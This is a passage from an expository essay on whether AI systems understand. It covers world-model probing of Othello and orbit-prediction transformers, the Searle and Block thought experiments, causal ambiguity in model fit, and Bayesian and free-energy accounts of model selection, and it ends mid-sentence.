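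The researchers also found a likely reason. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the transformer was more likely to give such boards the same answer. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. They had apparently learned only as much of the board as their training task required.

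This is consistent with the earlier interventions, since a network can use a board to choose moves without basing new learning on it. On a new task, judging which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on games reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for the one that started from random numbers. The low scores therefore don't show that the network had no information about the board.

### Kepler, Newton and the orbit experiments

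Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits as well as Kepler would also contain something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

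They then ran a version of the inductive bias test for continuous quantities. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and compared it with a program that had direct access to that state. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

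For a more direct check, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. They then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of 1,000 predictions each. The search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance, and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from the program with access to the true state, so the task was feasible.

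Vafa and colleagues call the five samples "galaxies" and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each. This conclusion is a little stronger than the experiment supports, because the samples were random draws from a single test set. Perhaps no simple law fits the predictions, and the search found a different coincidental fit each time. Either way, the transformer had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to forces.

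They also gave three commercial language models from 2025 a planet's positions and ten true force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems per model, and those models are well behind today's.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and traced the trouble to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, much as a language model treats words. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so bin 3,500 is initially no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours.

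The network had learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the coordinates from the tokens' lists of numbers, and got an R² of about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, and a network with such a poor map can't measure distances accurately.

To see what makes a good map, they trained small networks on a simpler problem, points moving back and forth in a wave. The map's error followed the approximate rule

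1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the amount of training data and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cuts it to about 45%. Doubling both leaves the map slightly worse than before. At larger scales extra data helped less and less, but reducing the bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a great deal.

The network can instead be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, and it worked less well than using bins. Liu and colleagues found that this was because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which teaches the network to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, networks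 using ordinary coordinates predicted better than networks using bins, whatever the amount of training data.

These networks still didn't find Newton's law. When they could see the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. In other words, the networks had something like Kepler's model. Liu and colleagues then cut the input to the last two positions. Newton's law needs no more than that, because over a short time step

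next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has no long arc to fit an ellipse to, but it can still work out the acceleration from the planet's current distance and direction. The results reversed with this restriction, and probes recovered the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at only about 0.9.

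The network with Newton's forces also predicted less accurately, so anyone choosing between the networks by their predictions would have picked Kepler's. Longer inputs gave smaller errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ellipse fitting being less sensitive to noise.

The finding about the original transformer still stands, but the reply undermines any general claim that transformers trained on orbits can't come to represent forces. Whether they do depends on the form of the input and how far back it goes. The reply doesn't establish that the improved network understands gravity. The evidence for both models comes from linear probes, which show that the force can be decoded from the network, but not that the network would apply it to a new task. The inductive bias test would address that directly. Liu and colleagues' simulated sun also had the same mass in every orbit, so the force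 depended only on the planet's position, whereas the earlier test varied the masses too.

Using such a network to discover unknown laws poses a further difficulty. Liu and colleagues knew that two positions would be enough because they knew the form of Newton's law. They also acknowledge that a probe requires the researcher to know what to look for.

### What competent behaviour proves

Some researchers have doubted that intelligent behaviour needs an internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can act well by responding to it directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) counters with a proof that if an agent is good enough at reaching a wide enough range of goals, one can calculate the rules of its environment from its choices alone.

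The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

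The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with a probability of 0.3, and an observer wants to learn this number by watching a competent robot. The observer gives the robot a goal involving 99 pulls. The robot can succeed by having the door open either at most r times or more than r times, and its actions reveal which outcome it is pursuing. A competent robot will pursue "more than 5" if r is 5 and "at most 60" if r is 60. It switches at the median number of openings, which here is 30, and dividing 30 by 100 gives the probability of 0.3. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

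Repeating this for every state and action yields a full set of transition probabilities. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lever, with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth for goals of depth 101 and within about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events, since an error of 0.007 is large compared with a probability of 0.001. Richens and colleagues prove that there is no such guarantee for agents that care only about the next step. Even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best.

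They also tried the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumptions further and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

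Unlike a probe, this method needs no access to the network's internals, and it recovers rules as well as states. But Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. The theorem holds for any competent agent, however it works, including a gigantic table that lists the right action for every situation and goal. A judge who rejected LOOK-UP for having the wrong structure therefore has no reason to accept an agent because of this theorem. A judge who defines understanding by ability would already have accepted the agent, because the theorem assumes that it is competent.

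The fixed list of states and fixed probabilities matter even more. The agent is given new goals, but always in the same environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in earlier work that agents adapting to changes in the environment itself need a causal model, which takes strictly more knowledge. Neither result covers what an agent will do when something happens that isn't on its list of states.

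### How far the evidence goes

Beckmann and Queloz think that findings about the internals of neural networks justify saying that the networks understand, provided one specifies the kind of understanding. They distinguish three grades. In one, conceptual understanding, a system has a single internal feature for the many appearances of a thing. Researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

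State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts and, at its best, keeps the facts up to date, as the Othello network does with its board. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that covers many facts. Their main example is a network that learned addition modulo 113, the task Freeborn also used. Nanda and another group of colleagues worked out how their version did the addition. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle with 113 steps and adds the rotations. For 55 + 71, the total is 126 steps, which is once around the circle and 13 more, so the answer is 13. The researchers disabled parts of this procedure and confirmed that the network depended on it.

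Finding a good mechanism in a network doesn't show that the network usually relies on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and vary greatly in quality, a view close to Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out its last digits. In logic problems, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible can overpower it. Anyone relying on such a mechanism needs evidence that it determines the output in the cases that matter, and good scores across many tasks don't provide that.

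A system whose model is always in control may still be unable to acquire another one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) shows this with two imaginary systems that have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes that the mapmaker never thought of. Each then receives reports on all fifteen possible connections between six places in a different environment. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old one. No question about the first environment, however difficult, could have revealed this difference beforehand.

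On this basis, Wu accepts that the Othello network has a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But the experiments don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples of play. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar distinction between crystallised understanding, which a system acquired in training, and fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle when it meets a new problem.

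Wu also distinguishes being told a new rule from finding it in examples. A system might correctly apply any rule stated to it in full, yet be unable to find a rule from examples, even when only one rule fits them. A demonstration in which an engineer explains the new situation to the machine is therefore weak evidence about how it will cope without an explanation.

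## Asking whether fit is enough

Suppose researchers have found a model inside a system that the system uses and that predicts well. If understanding is nothing more than fit, that is enough for the system to understand. Kott and Alberts worded their suggestion too loosely to test, so it helps to begin with a more careful version.

### The claim at full strength

Fit has to include predicting new observations, in situations the system has not met, as well as matching past ones. Ilya Sutskever, a leading architect of current AI models, has argued that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. Sutskever's example is a detective story. A program that has to predict the murderer's name can't rely on a stock guess like "the butler", because the right answer depends on the facts, lies and motives in that plot.

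Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, discuss this argument and defend a more cautious view. They say that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes the domain less surprising. They contrast Kepler with an imaginary stenographer. Kepler used a model of how the planets move to reduce two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws. The stenographer shortens the same records by rewriting them in shorthand, which uses no such model and predicts nothing new.

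The claim to test is that a system understands a situation to the extent that it has and uses an internal model that predicts or explains its observations, including new ones, and that understanding requires nothing else.

### A computer made of dominoes

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system could have a perfect world model and still fail to understand. Their first case, from Douglas Hofstadter's 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, involves dominoes on springs that stand up again shortly after they fall. Signals can run along chains of these dominoes, split, join and loop, so someone could build a computer out of them.

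This computer tests whether a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and pushes the first. The network then tries possible divisors. The dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall if one of them works, and those in a "prime stretch" fall if none does.

An observer asks why one domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A model that tracks every domino can show that the domino's neighbours never fell, that their neighbours never fell either, and so on back to the first push. This explanation is true, and the model predicts every domino correctly. But the model contains nothing about numbers, so it leaves out the fact that 641 is prime, which explains the whole pattern.

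Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review of Hofstadter's book, accepts this argument and calls it arbitrary to treat small-scale explanations as more fundamental. It adds that Hofstadter eventually disowns the argument, on the grounds that physical law alone determines what the material does. The domino model also has its own uses, such as finding faults. If a domino sticks in the loop that tests for division by 3, the machine may report that 9 is prime, and only someone who tracks the dominoes will discover why.

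### Adding primality to the model

The obvious reply is that an internal model can contain more than dominoes. Its designer could add a state for whether the number in the input stretch is prime, and a rule connecting that state to the divisor stretch. The state has to concern whatever number the input stretch holds, which may change from 641 to 642, because 641 could never stop being prime. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, a paper on the formal theory of knowledge, points out that if a number is prime, there is no possible world in which it isn't.

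Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and argue that it would make the case for world models impossible to refute. If a state can be any abstraction, defenders of world models can answer every objection by adding another state. Their claim becomes that world models capture understanding "if we put understanding into the states", which is circular.

This is a good answer to someone who adds the state only after hearing the objection. It is much weaker against a claim about a particular system, because researchers can test whether that system represents primality. They can try to decode the representation, change it and watch the effect, as they did with the Othello board. They can also ask what the divisor stretch will do for 643. A system that represents primality can work out that 643 is prime, because no number from 2 to 25 divides it, and predict that the stretch will stay standing. It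 can make the same prediction for a machine built to the same design from water pipes. A system that tracks only dominoes has to simulate the whole cascade for 643, and cannot predict what the pipes will do. If the judge names the state before running these tests, the results can refute the claim.

"Understanding is fit" is a proposed definition, so no experiment can refute it, but we can ask whether it sorts systems usefully. The domino case is some evidence against it, because the domino model already fits everything that dominoes can do, and so seeking better fit would never have led anyone to add primality. A model fits observations as described in some vocabulary, and someone has to choose a vocabulary that suits the questions.

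### Checking a proof

The second case concerns mathematics. Henri Poincaré observed that most people aren't satisfied with checking that each step of a proof is valid. They also want to know why the steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another".

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a simple example. If there were only finitely many, we could list them all, multiply them together and add 1 to get a number N. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so N is either a new prime or divisible by a prime missing from the list, and in both cases the list was incomplete. For instance, if the list were 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, N would be 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A program can confirm each step without representing the reason for multiplying the primes and adding 1, which is to get a number that no prime on the list divides.

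Don Zagier's 1990 proof makes the gap much wider. It shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime p, Zagier considers all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which

x² + 4yz = p

For p = 13 there are three triples, (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a strange-looking rule, in three parts, that pairs up the triples. For 13 it pairs (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3) unpaired. The rule always leaves exactly one triple unpaired, so the number of triples is odd. A second rule swaps y and z. Since the number of triples is odd, this rule must also leave at least one unpaired, and in that triple y equals z. For 13 it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1² = 3² + 2².

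Each step of the proof is easy to check, yet Gupta and Pruthi report that many mathematicians who can verify the proof struggle to understand it. They list abilities that verification doesn't provide, such as picking out the key step, explaining why the set of triples was a natural choice, and outlining the strategy.

A defender of fit can reply that these abilities also depend on a model, but of the proof's strategy rather than its steps. Zagier's formula becomes a sum of two squares whenever y = z, so the aim is to find such a triple. Swapping y and z will find one if the number of triples is odd, and the strange rule serves only to show that it is odd. Unlike someone who has only checked the steps, someone who represents the proof as goals and the means to reach them can predict that any other argument that the number is odd would work just as well. Gupta and Pruthi are therefore right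 about a model that contains only the steps, but they don't show that a model of the strategy would still leave something out.

### Bohr's atom

Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits, each with a fixed energy. When an electron jumps to a lower orbit, the atom emits light whose frequency depends on the difference in energy. In hydrogen, the energy of orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts. A jump from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.9 electronvolts, which is red light. This explains why hot hydrogen gives off light in sharp lines rather than a continuous spread of colours.

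The philosopher Karl Popper held that understanding a theory means understanding the problem it was meant to solve. Someone who can picture Bohr's orbits but has never heard of spectral lines doesn't see why electrons should jump between orbits. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that a system could simulate the jumps correctly and still not understand the theory.

This is the weakest of the three cases. On the fit view, a person who only pictures the orbits understands little, because they have not connected the model to the observations it explains. Once they can work out the red line, they mainly lack the historical fact that Bohr had this problem in mind. The history is also less tidy than Popper's version, since Bohr was working on why atoms are stable before he turned to spectral lines. A student could get the history wrong and still understand hydrogen. But knowing what problem each part of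 a theory solves matters to someone who may have to revise it, because it shows what would go unexplained without that part.

### The Chinese room

In these three cases, we take for granted that the machine's model is about something and ask whether it covers enough. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that a program's symbols are about anything. His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it fitted the story to a stored model of what usually happens in restaurants.

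Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing such a program's work by hand in a locked room. People outside pass in a story and questions, all written in Chinese. He follows English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and sending other symbols back. The instructions are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the program has nothing more than he has in the room.

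The best-known response is the systems reply, which grants that the person doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of person, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, John McCarthy (1980) calls the person in Searle's argument Mr Hyde and the process that person has memorised Dr Jekyll. McCarthy agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but contends that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. This distinction exposes a gap in Searle's argument, because what is true of whatever runs a process needn't be true of the process. For example, the same computer can run one program that plays chess well and another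 that plays it badly. But the distinction doesn't establish that the process understands Chinese.

The robot reply matters more for a claim about fit because it brings in observations. If the computer is put in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols will be connected to things in the world. Searle replies that the person inside would only receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. But these connections exist whether or not the person knows about them. They are bridge principles in Freeborn's sense, and they could give the symbols their content.

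Researchers are still deeply divided over whether they do, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In 1990 Stevan Harnad restated the difficulty as the symbol-grounding problem, which the book compares to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models lack the intentions that literal meaning requires, but allows that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what the models produce.

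Searle's argument is little help in deciding whether to rely on a machine. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no way to identify machines that will answer badly.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives a counterexample that is easier to apply. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would have said. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random, and prints its next line. The machine converses as well as Aunt Bertha would, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought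 of every reply in advance.

Block used this argument against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, but it works equally well against the view that understanding is just getting a perfect score. The machine is LOOK-UP with no missing entries, so testing it on new questions for an hour wouldn't reveal that it only looks up its answers.

Many people reply that nobody could build it. Block himself mentions an estimate of 10^1500 conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes further. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers that someone could ask the machine to add, so no finite list could cover open-ended conversation. The rulebook in Searle's room must therefore contain general methods as well as answers. Choi proposes to measure the difference by

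I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length of its full description. A table with a 100-word reply for each of 10^400 possible exchanges has a log N of about 1,300 bits and a C of about 10^403 bits, so I is practically zero. A method for multiplying numbers of any length has a fixed C, while N grows without limit. Choi calls the first memorising and the second knowing. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) similarly proposes judging what someone knows by the infinite families of questions they can answer quickly, and not by single answers.

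Block has two answers. First, the machine only needs to be logically possible, because the view under attack is about what intelligence is. Second, anyone who rejects the machine because it stores its replies in a list has already conceded that internal workings matter. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence. But Block's second answer seems right, and it does little harm to the careful version of the fit claim, which already requires an internal model. The only addition needed is that a list of answers doesn't count as such a model.

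Block's other machine is harder to dismiss in this way. It calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and uses the results to make a robot behave just as that person would. It has no list of replies, and it can run for a year as easily as for an hour. Block thinks, more tentatively, that the machine isn't doing philosophy when it imitates a philosopher, because it is only computing particles. Like the domino tracker, it has a complete model in a vocabulary that doesn't suit the subject. But Block's example doesn't rule out that the machine is also running a process that does understand, as McCarthy said of Dr Jekyll.

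### Giving and asking for reasons

A more radical objection is that understanding isn't inside a system. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) draws on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom. For Brandom, meaning depends on a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment. Other people can then ask for reasons, draw consequences, and hold the speaker responsible if the assertion is wrong.

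Part of Fenoglio's argument, which follows Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, is that no fact about an isolated system settles which rule is correct. If a machine's sums all agree with addition, they also agree with a rule that matches addition so far but departs from it tomorrow. Fenoglio holds that people settle which rule is correct by correcting each other. A world model is therefore "a representation without a practice", and making it richer only gives people a more elaborate object to interpret.

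Fenoglio considers an objection based on JEPA, a design by Yann LeCun that learns to discard details that don't help it predict, and so seems to work out for itself what is relevant. Fenoglio replies that its designers set the objective, so people still decide which details it may safely lose. That is a fair point about many systems, including the thermostat in the cold room, since people decide what temperature is comfortable.

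But Fenoglio also says that no behaviour could show that a machine had joined the practice, because joining is a matter of social standing. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing. This criterion doesn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, or a good medical program from a useless one, since nobody holds any of them to account. It therefore can't help a hospital choose between two programs, though it may help decide who is responsible when a program causes harm.

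Queloz and Beckmann connect understanding with social life in a better way. They suggest that people have the concept of understanding because they need to know whom to trust and learn from. People can't watch a pilot handle every possible emergency, so they look for signs that the pilot's knowledge is organised in a way that will help the pilot handle new ones. The need is social, but they are looking for a state of the pilot's mind. Similarly, people agreed on the length of a metre, but their agreement doesn't change the length of a table.

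### Models that fit equally well

The last objection is that fit may not pick out a single model, even granting that understanding depends on an internal model and that fit is the right kind of test. Kott and Alberts themselves say that understanding a situation has to include perceptions of cause and effect, but two models that disagree about which is the cause and which is the effect can match the same observations exactly.

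In an invented example, a maintenance system monitors a pump for 100 hours. The pump both vibrates and runs hot for 40 hours, only vibrates for 10, only runs hot for 10, and does neither for 40. In one model, vibration causes heat. The pump vibrates half the time, and runs hot in 80% of the hours when it vibrates and 20% of the others. In another, heat causes vibration. The pump runs hot half the time, and vibrates in 80% of the hours when it is hot and 20% of the others. In a third, the pump is under a heavy load that no sensor measures for half the time. Vibration and heat each occur in about 89% of heavy-load hours and 11% of the others, and neither affects the other.

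| | Vibration causes heat | Heat causes vibration | Hidden load causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating and hot | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Vibrating only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hot only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Hot, if someone clamps the pump still | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Vibrating, if someone keeps the pump cool | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The first four rows are the same for every model. Another thousand hours of observation would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't favour any of the three models. The models differ only in their predictions about interventions, which are actions that set one quantity directly. If vibration causes heat, clamping the pump cuts the hot hours from 50% to 20%. In the other two models, clamping makes no difference, so an engineer who wrongly assumes that vibration causes heat will buy a clamp that doesn't reduce the overheating.

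A defender of fit can answer that the result of clamping the pump is also an observation. If the clamped pump is hot for 20 of the next 100 hours, the first model fits and the others don't. Cooling the pump would distinguish between the other two models. The order of events can also help, but it can mislead, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. This answer saves the claim by extending fit to the results of interventions, including ones nobody has tried. A system that has only watched may then fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about what to do. As the orbit experiments showed, the model that predicts best need not represent the causes.

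### What is left of the claim

Fitting the observations so far is not enough for understanding, because Block's tape and all three models of the pump fit them. We can still make the narrower claim that a system understands a particular target to the extent that it has and uses a model that represents the target in terms suited to the questions being asked, works out answers instead of listing them, and is right about new cases and interventions. Someone who agrees with Searle or Fenoglio may still refuse to call this understanding, but would have no reason to expect the system to perform worse.

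Fit also remains evidence of understanding. A model that keeps failing to predict what it should is a poor basis for understanding, whichever definition one prefers. Successful predictions are stronger evidence when the cases are new, and stronger still when they include the results of actions.

Kott and Alberts predict that a system will fail if it needs a drastically new model and succeed if it doesn't. The prediction of failure holds for a system confined to its available models, however understanding is defined. The prediction of success doesn't follow, because the maintenance system could have all three models of the pump available, need no others, and still act on the wrong one.

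## Fitting observations to the available models and checking the fit

A system with several available models has to work out which of them its observations support. The standard method is Bayes's rule, which uses the probability each model gives an observation to calculate the probability of the model itself. But the rule only divides probability among the models on the list. If all of them are poor, the system will still favour one, unless it has some other way to detect the problem.

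### Three models and one reading

Suppose that someone has buried a vibration sensor beside a track, and that it reports the strongest frequency in the ground to the nearest hertz (cycle per second). The system has three models of what may be passing: a vehicle, an animal or a person on foot. It starts by treating them as equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 1/3. The sensor then reports 17 hertz. In this invented example, the vehicle model gives that reading a probability of 0.001, the animal model 0.0001 and the walker model 0.00001. Statisticians call these figures likelihoods. Bayes's rule combines them with the priors:

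P(model | observation) = P(model) × P(observation | model) / P(observation)

For the vehicle, the numerator is 1/3 × 0.001, or 0.000333. The denominator is the sum of the corresponding products for all three models, which is 0.000370. Dividing gives the vehicle a posterior probability (the probability after the observation) of about 90%. The animal gets 9% and the walker 1%.

The system is now 90% confident in a model that gave the reading a one-in-a-thousand chance. This happens because normalization removes the absolute sizes of the models' likelihoods and keeps only their ratios. Likelihoods of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 would have produced exactly the same posterior.

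Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) give a more extreme case in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. A food inspector assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes with salmonella and a careless one 20%. She tests five dishes and all are positive. The likelihood of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so if she began undecided, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Yet even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, a hypothesis she had not considered before.

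Any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable, so a low likelihood alone doesn't show that a model fits badly. Any sequence of ten fair coin tosses, for example, has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore suggest that people typically look for a new hypothesis when the evidence was improbable under every hypothesis they had listed and more probable evidence had seemed possible. The inspector's case meets both conditions. A careless kitchen had a 33% chance of producing no infected dishes and a 41% chance of producing one.

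### Prediction error and free energy

Neuroscientists have another account of how a system fits observations to a model, called predictive processing. In this account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its estimates when the predictions are wrong. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) reviews the best-known version, which Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back the errors, and each level adjusts its estimate to reduce them. When experimenters show a different image to each eye, people see one image and then the other, not a blend, as if the brain were switching between two hypotheses about the input. Researchers have also found that the visual cortex in rodents responds to a mismatch between the animal's running and what it sees, which is good evidence for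 error signals but not for the whole theory.

The controller in the cold room can use the same method. It predicted 18 degrees and the thermometer shows 14, so it looks for the temperature x that makes this sum smallest:

H = 3 × (14 − x)² + 1 × (x − 18)²

The numbers 3 and 1 are precisions, or inverse variances, and they set how heavily each error counts. The thermometer is three times as precise as the prediction. The sum is smallest at x = 15, which is the prediction plus three quarters of the error. *Perceptual multistability* (2025) gives this as the Bayesian update for a simple estimate, and Jiang and Rao show more generally that minimising the errors in their model yields the most probable estimate under Bayes's rule.

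But at x = 15 the sum is still 12. If the controller's model and precisions were right, the minimum sum would average 1 and would exceed 12 only about once in 1,900 readings. The best estimate this model allows is 15 degrees, but a remaining error this large shows that something is wrong with the model or the thermometer.

Variational free energy extends this idea to a belief spread over several possibilities. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) defines it as

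F = E_q[ ln q(s) − ln P(o, s) ]

Here o is the observation, s the hidden state that caused it, q(s) the system's current belief about that state, and E_q the average over that belief. F is never lower than −ln P(o), the "surprise" of the observation.

In the sensor example, F is 9.2 if the system leaves its belief at one third for each model. It falls to its minimum, 7.9, at the posterior of 90%, 9% and 1%. About 7.2 of this measures how badly the belief accounts for the reading, and 0.7 measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The minimum equals −ln 0.00037, so free energy keeps the number that Bayes's rule divides out. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of statistical methods, describes the ordinary Bayesian posterior in the same way, as the belief that best balances closeness to the data against closeness to the prior. On this view,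 the posterior is still a reasonable compromise when every model is false, if one accepts those measures of closeness.

Yufik, Friston and Moran (2022), in *Understanding in the human and the machine*, go further and treat understanding as an especially efficient way of minimising free energy. Their article, which introduces papers that grew out of a workshop for US Air Force research bodies, makes a proposal close to that of Kott and Alberts. In their example, an observer sees a cat and a dog running, then grasps that the dog is chasing the cat. This relation explains why the cat is running, implies that a faster dog will catch it, and rules out many irrelevant possibilities, such as the cat stopping to groom itself. Minimising free energy favours such models because it rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. However, the formula can only score the idea of chasing once the system has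 it. Yufik and colleagues attribute the idea to self-organisation in the human brain and leave the question of how neurons do this to future research.

### How a system can hide its own errors

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that when an agent's model is wrong in a way that matters, the agent can't reduce its free energy to a satisfactory level by perceiving, learning or acting, so it has to select another model or change the model's structure. That level depends on what the agent is trying to do.

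A persistent error could be a useful sign that the model doesn't fit, but a system that minimises error can hide that sign, for example by adjusting the precisions. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual rule, which lowers the precision of a source when its squared errors are larger than the system expected. Suppose the thermometer keeps reading 4 degrees below the prediction, and the controller lowers its precision to 1/16, the inverse of the squared error. The best estimate becomes 17.8 degrees, and the minimum of H drops from 12 to 0.94, which looks ordinary. This is the right result if the thermometer is faulty, but if the window is open, the controller is discounting a correct reading.

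The other way is to act. In active inference, an agent can change its beliefs to match its observations or change the world to match its predictions. The controller could turn up the heating until the room reached 18 degrees, which would remove the error but leave the window open. Anyone monitoring such a system should therefore record its precisions and the effort it is using, as well as its errors.

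### When the true model is not on the list

Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Nearly every model is misspecified by this definition, so in practice people worry about models that are far from the true process. Jewson points out that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally don't fix misspecification.

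The vibration sensor shows why. Suppose it also records whether the ground shakes hard in each second. The vehicle model predicts hard shaking in 80% of seconds, the animal model in 30% and the walker model in 10%. The real source is a generator that somebody has parked nearby, which shakes the ground hard in half of them. After 100 seconds, 50 of them with hard shaking, the odds for an animal over a vehicle are

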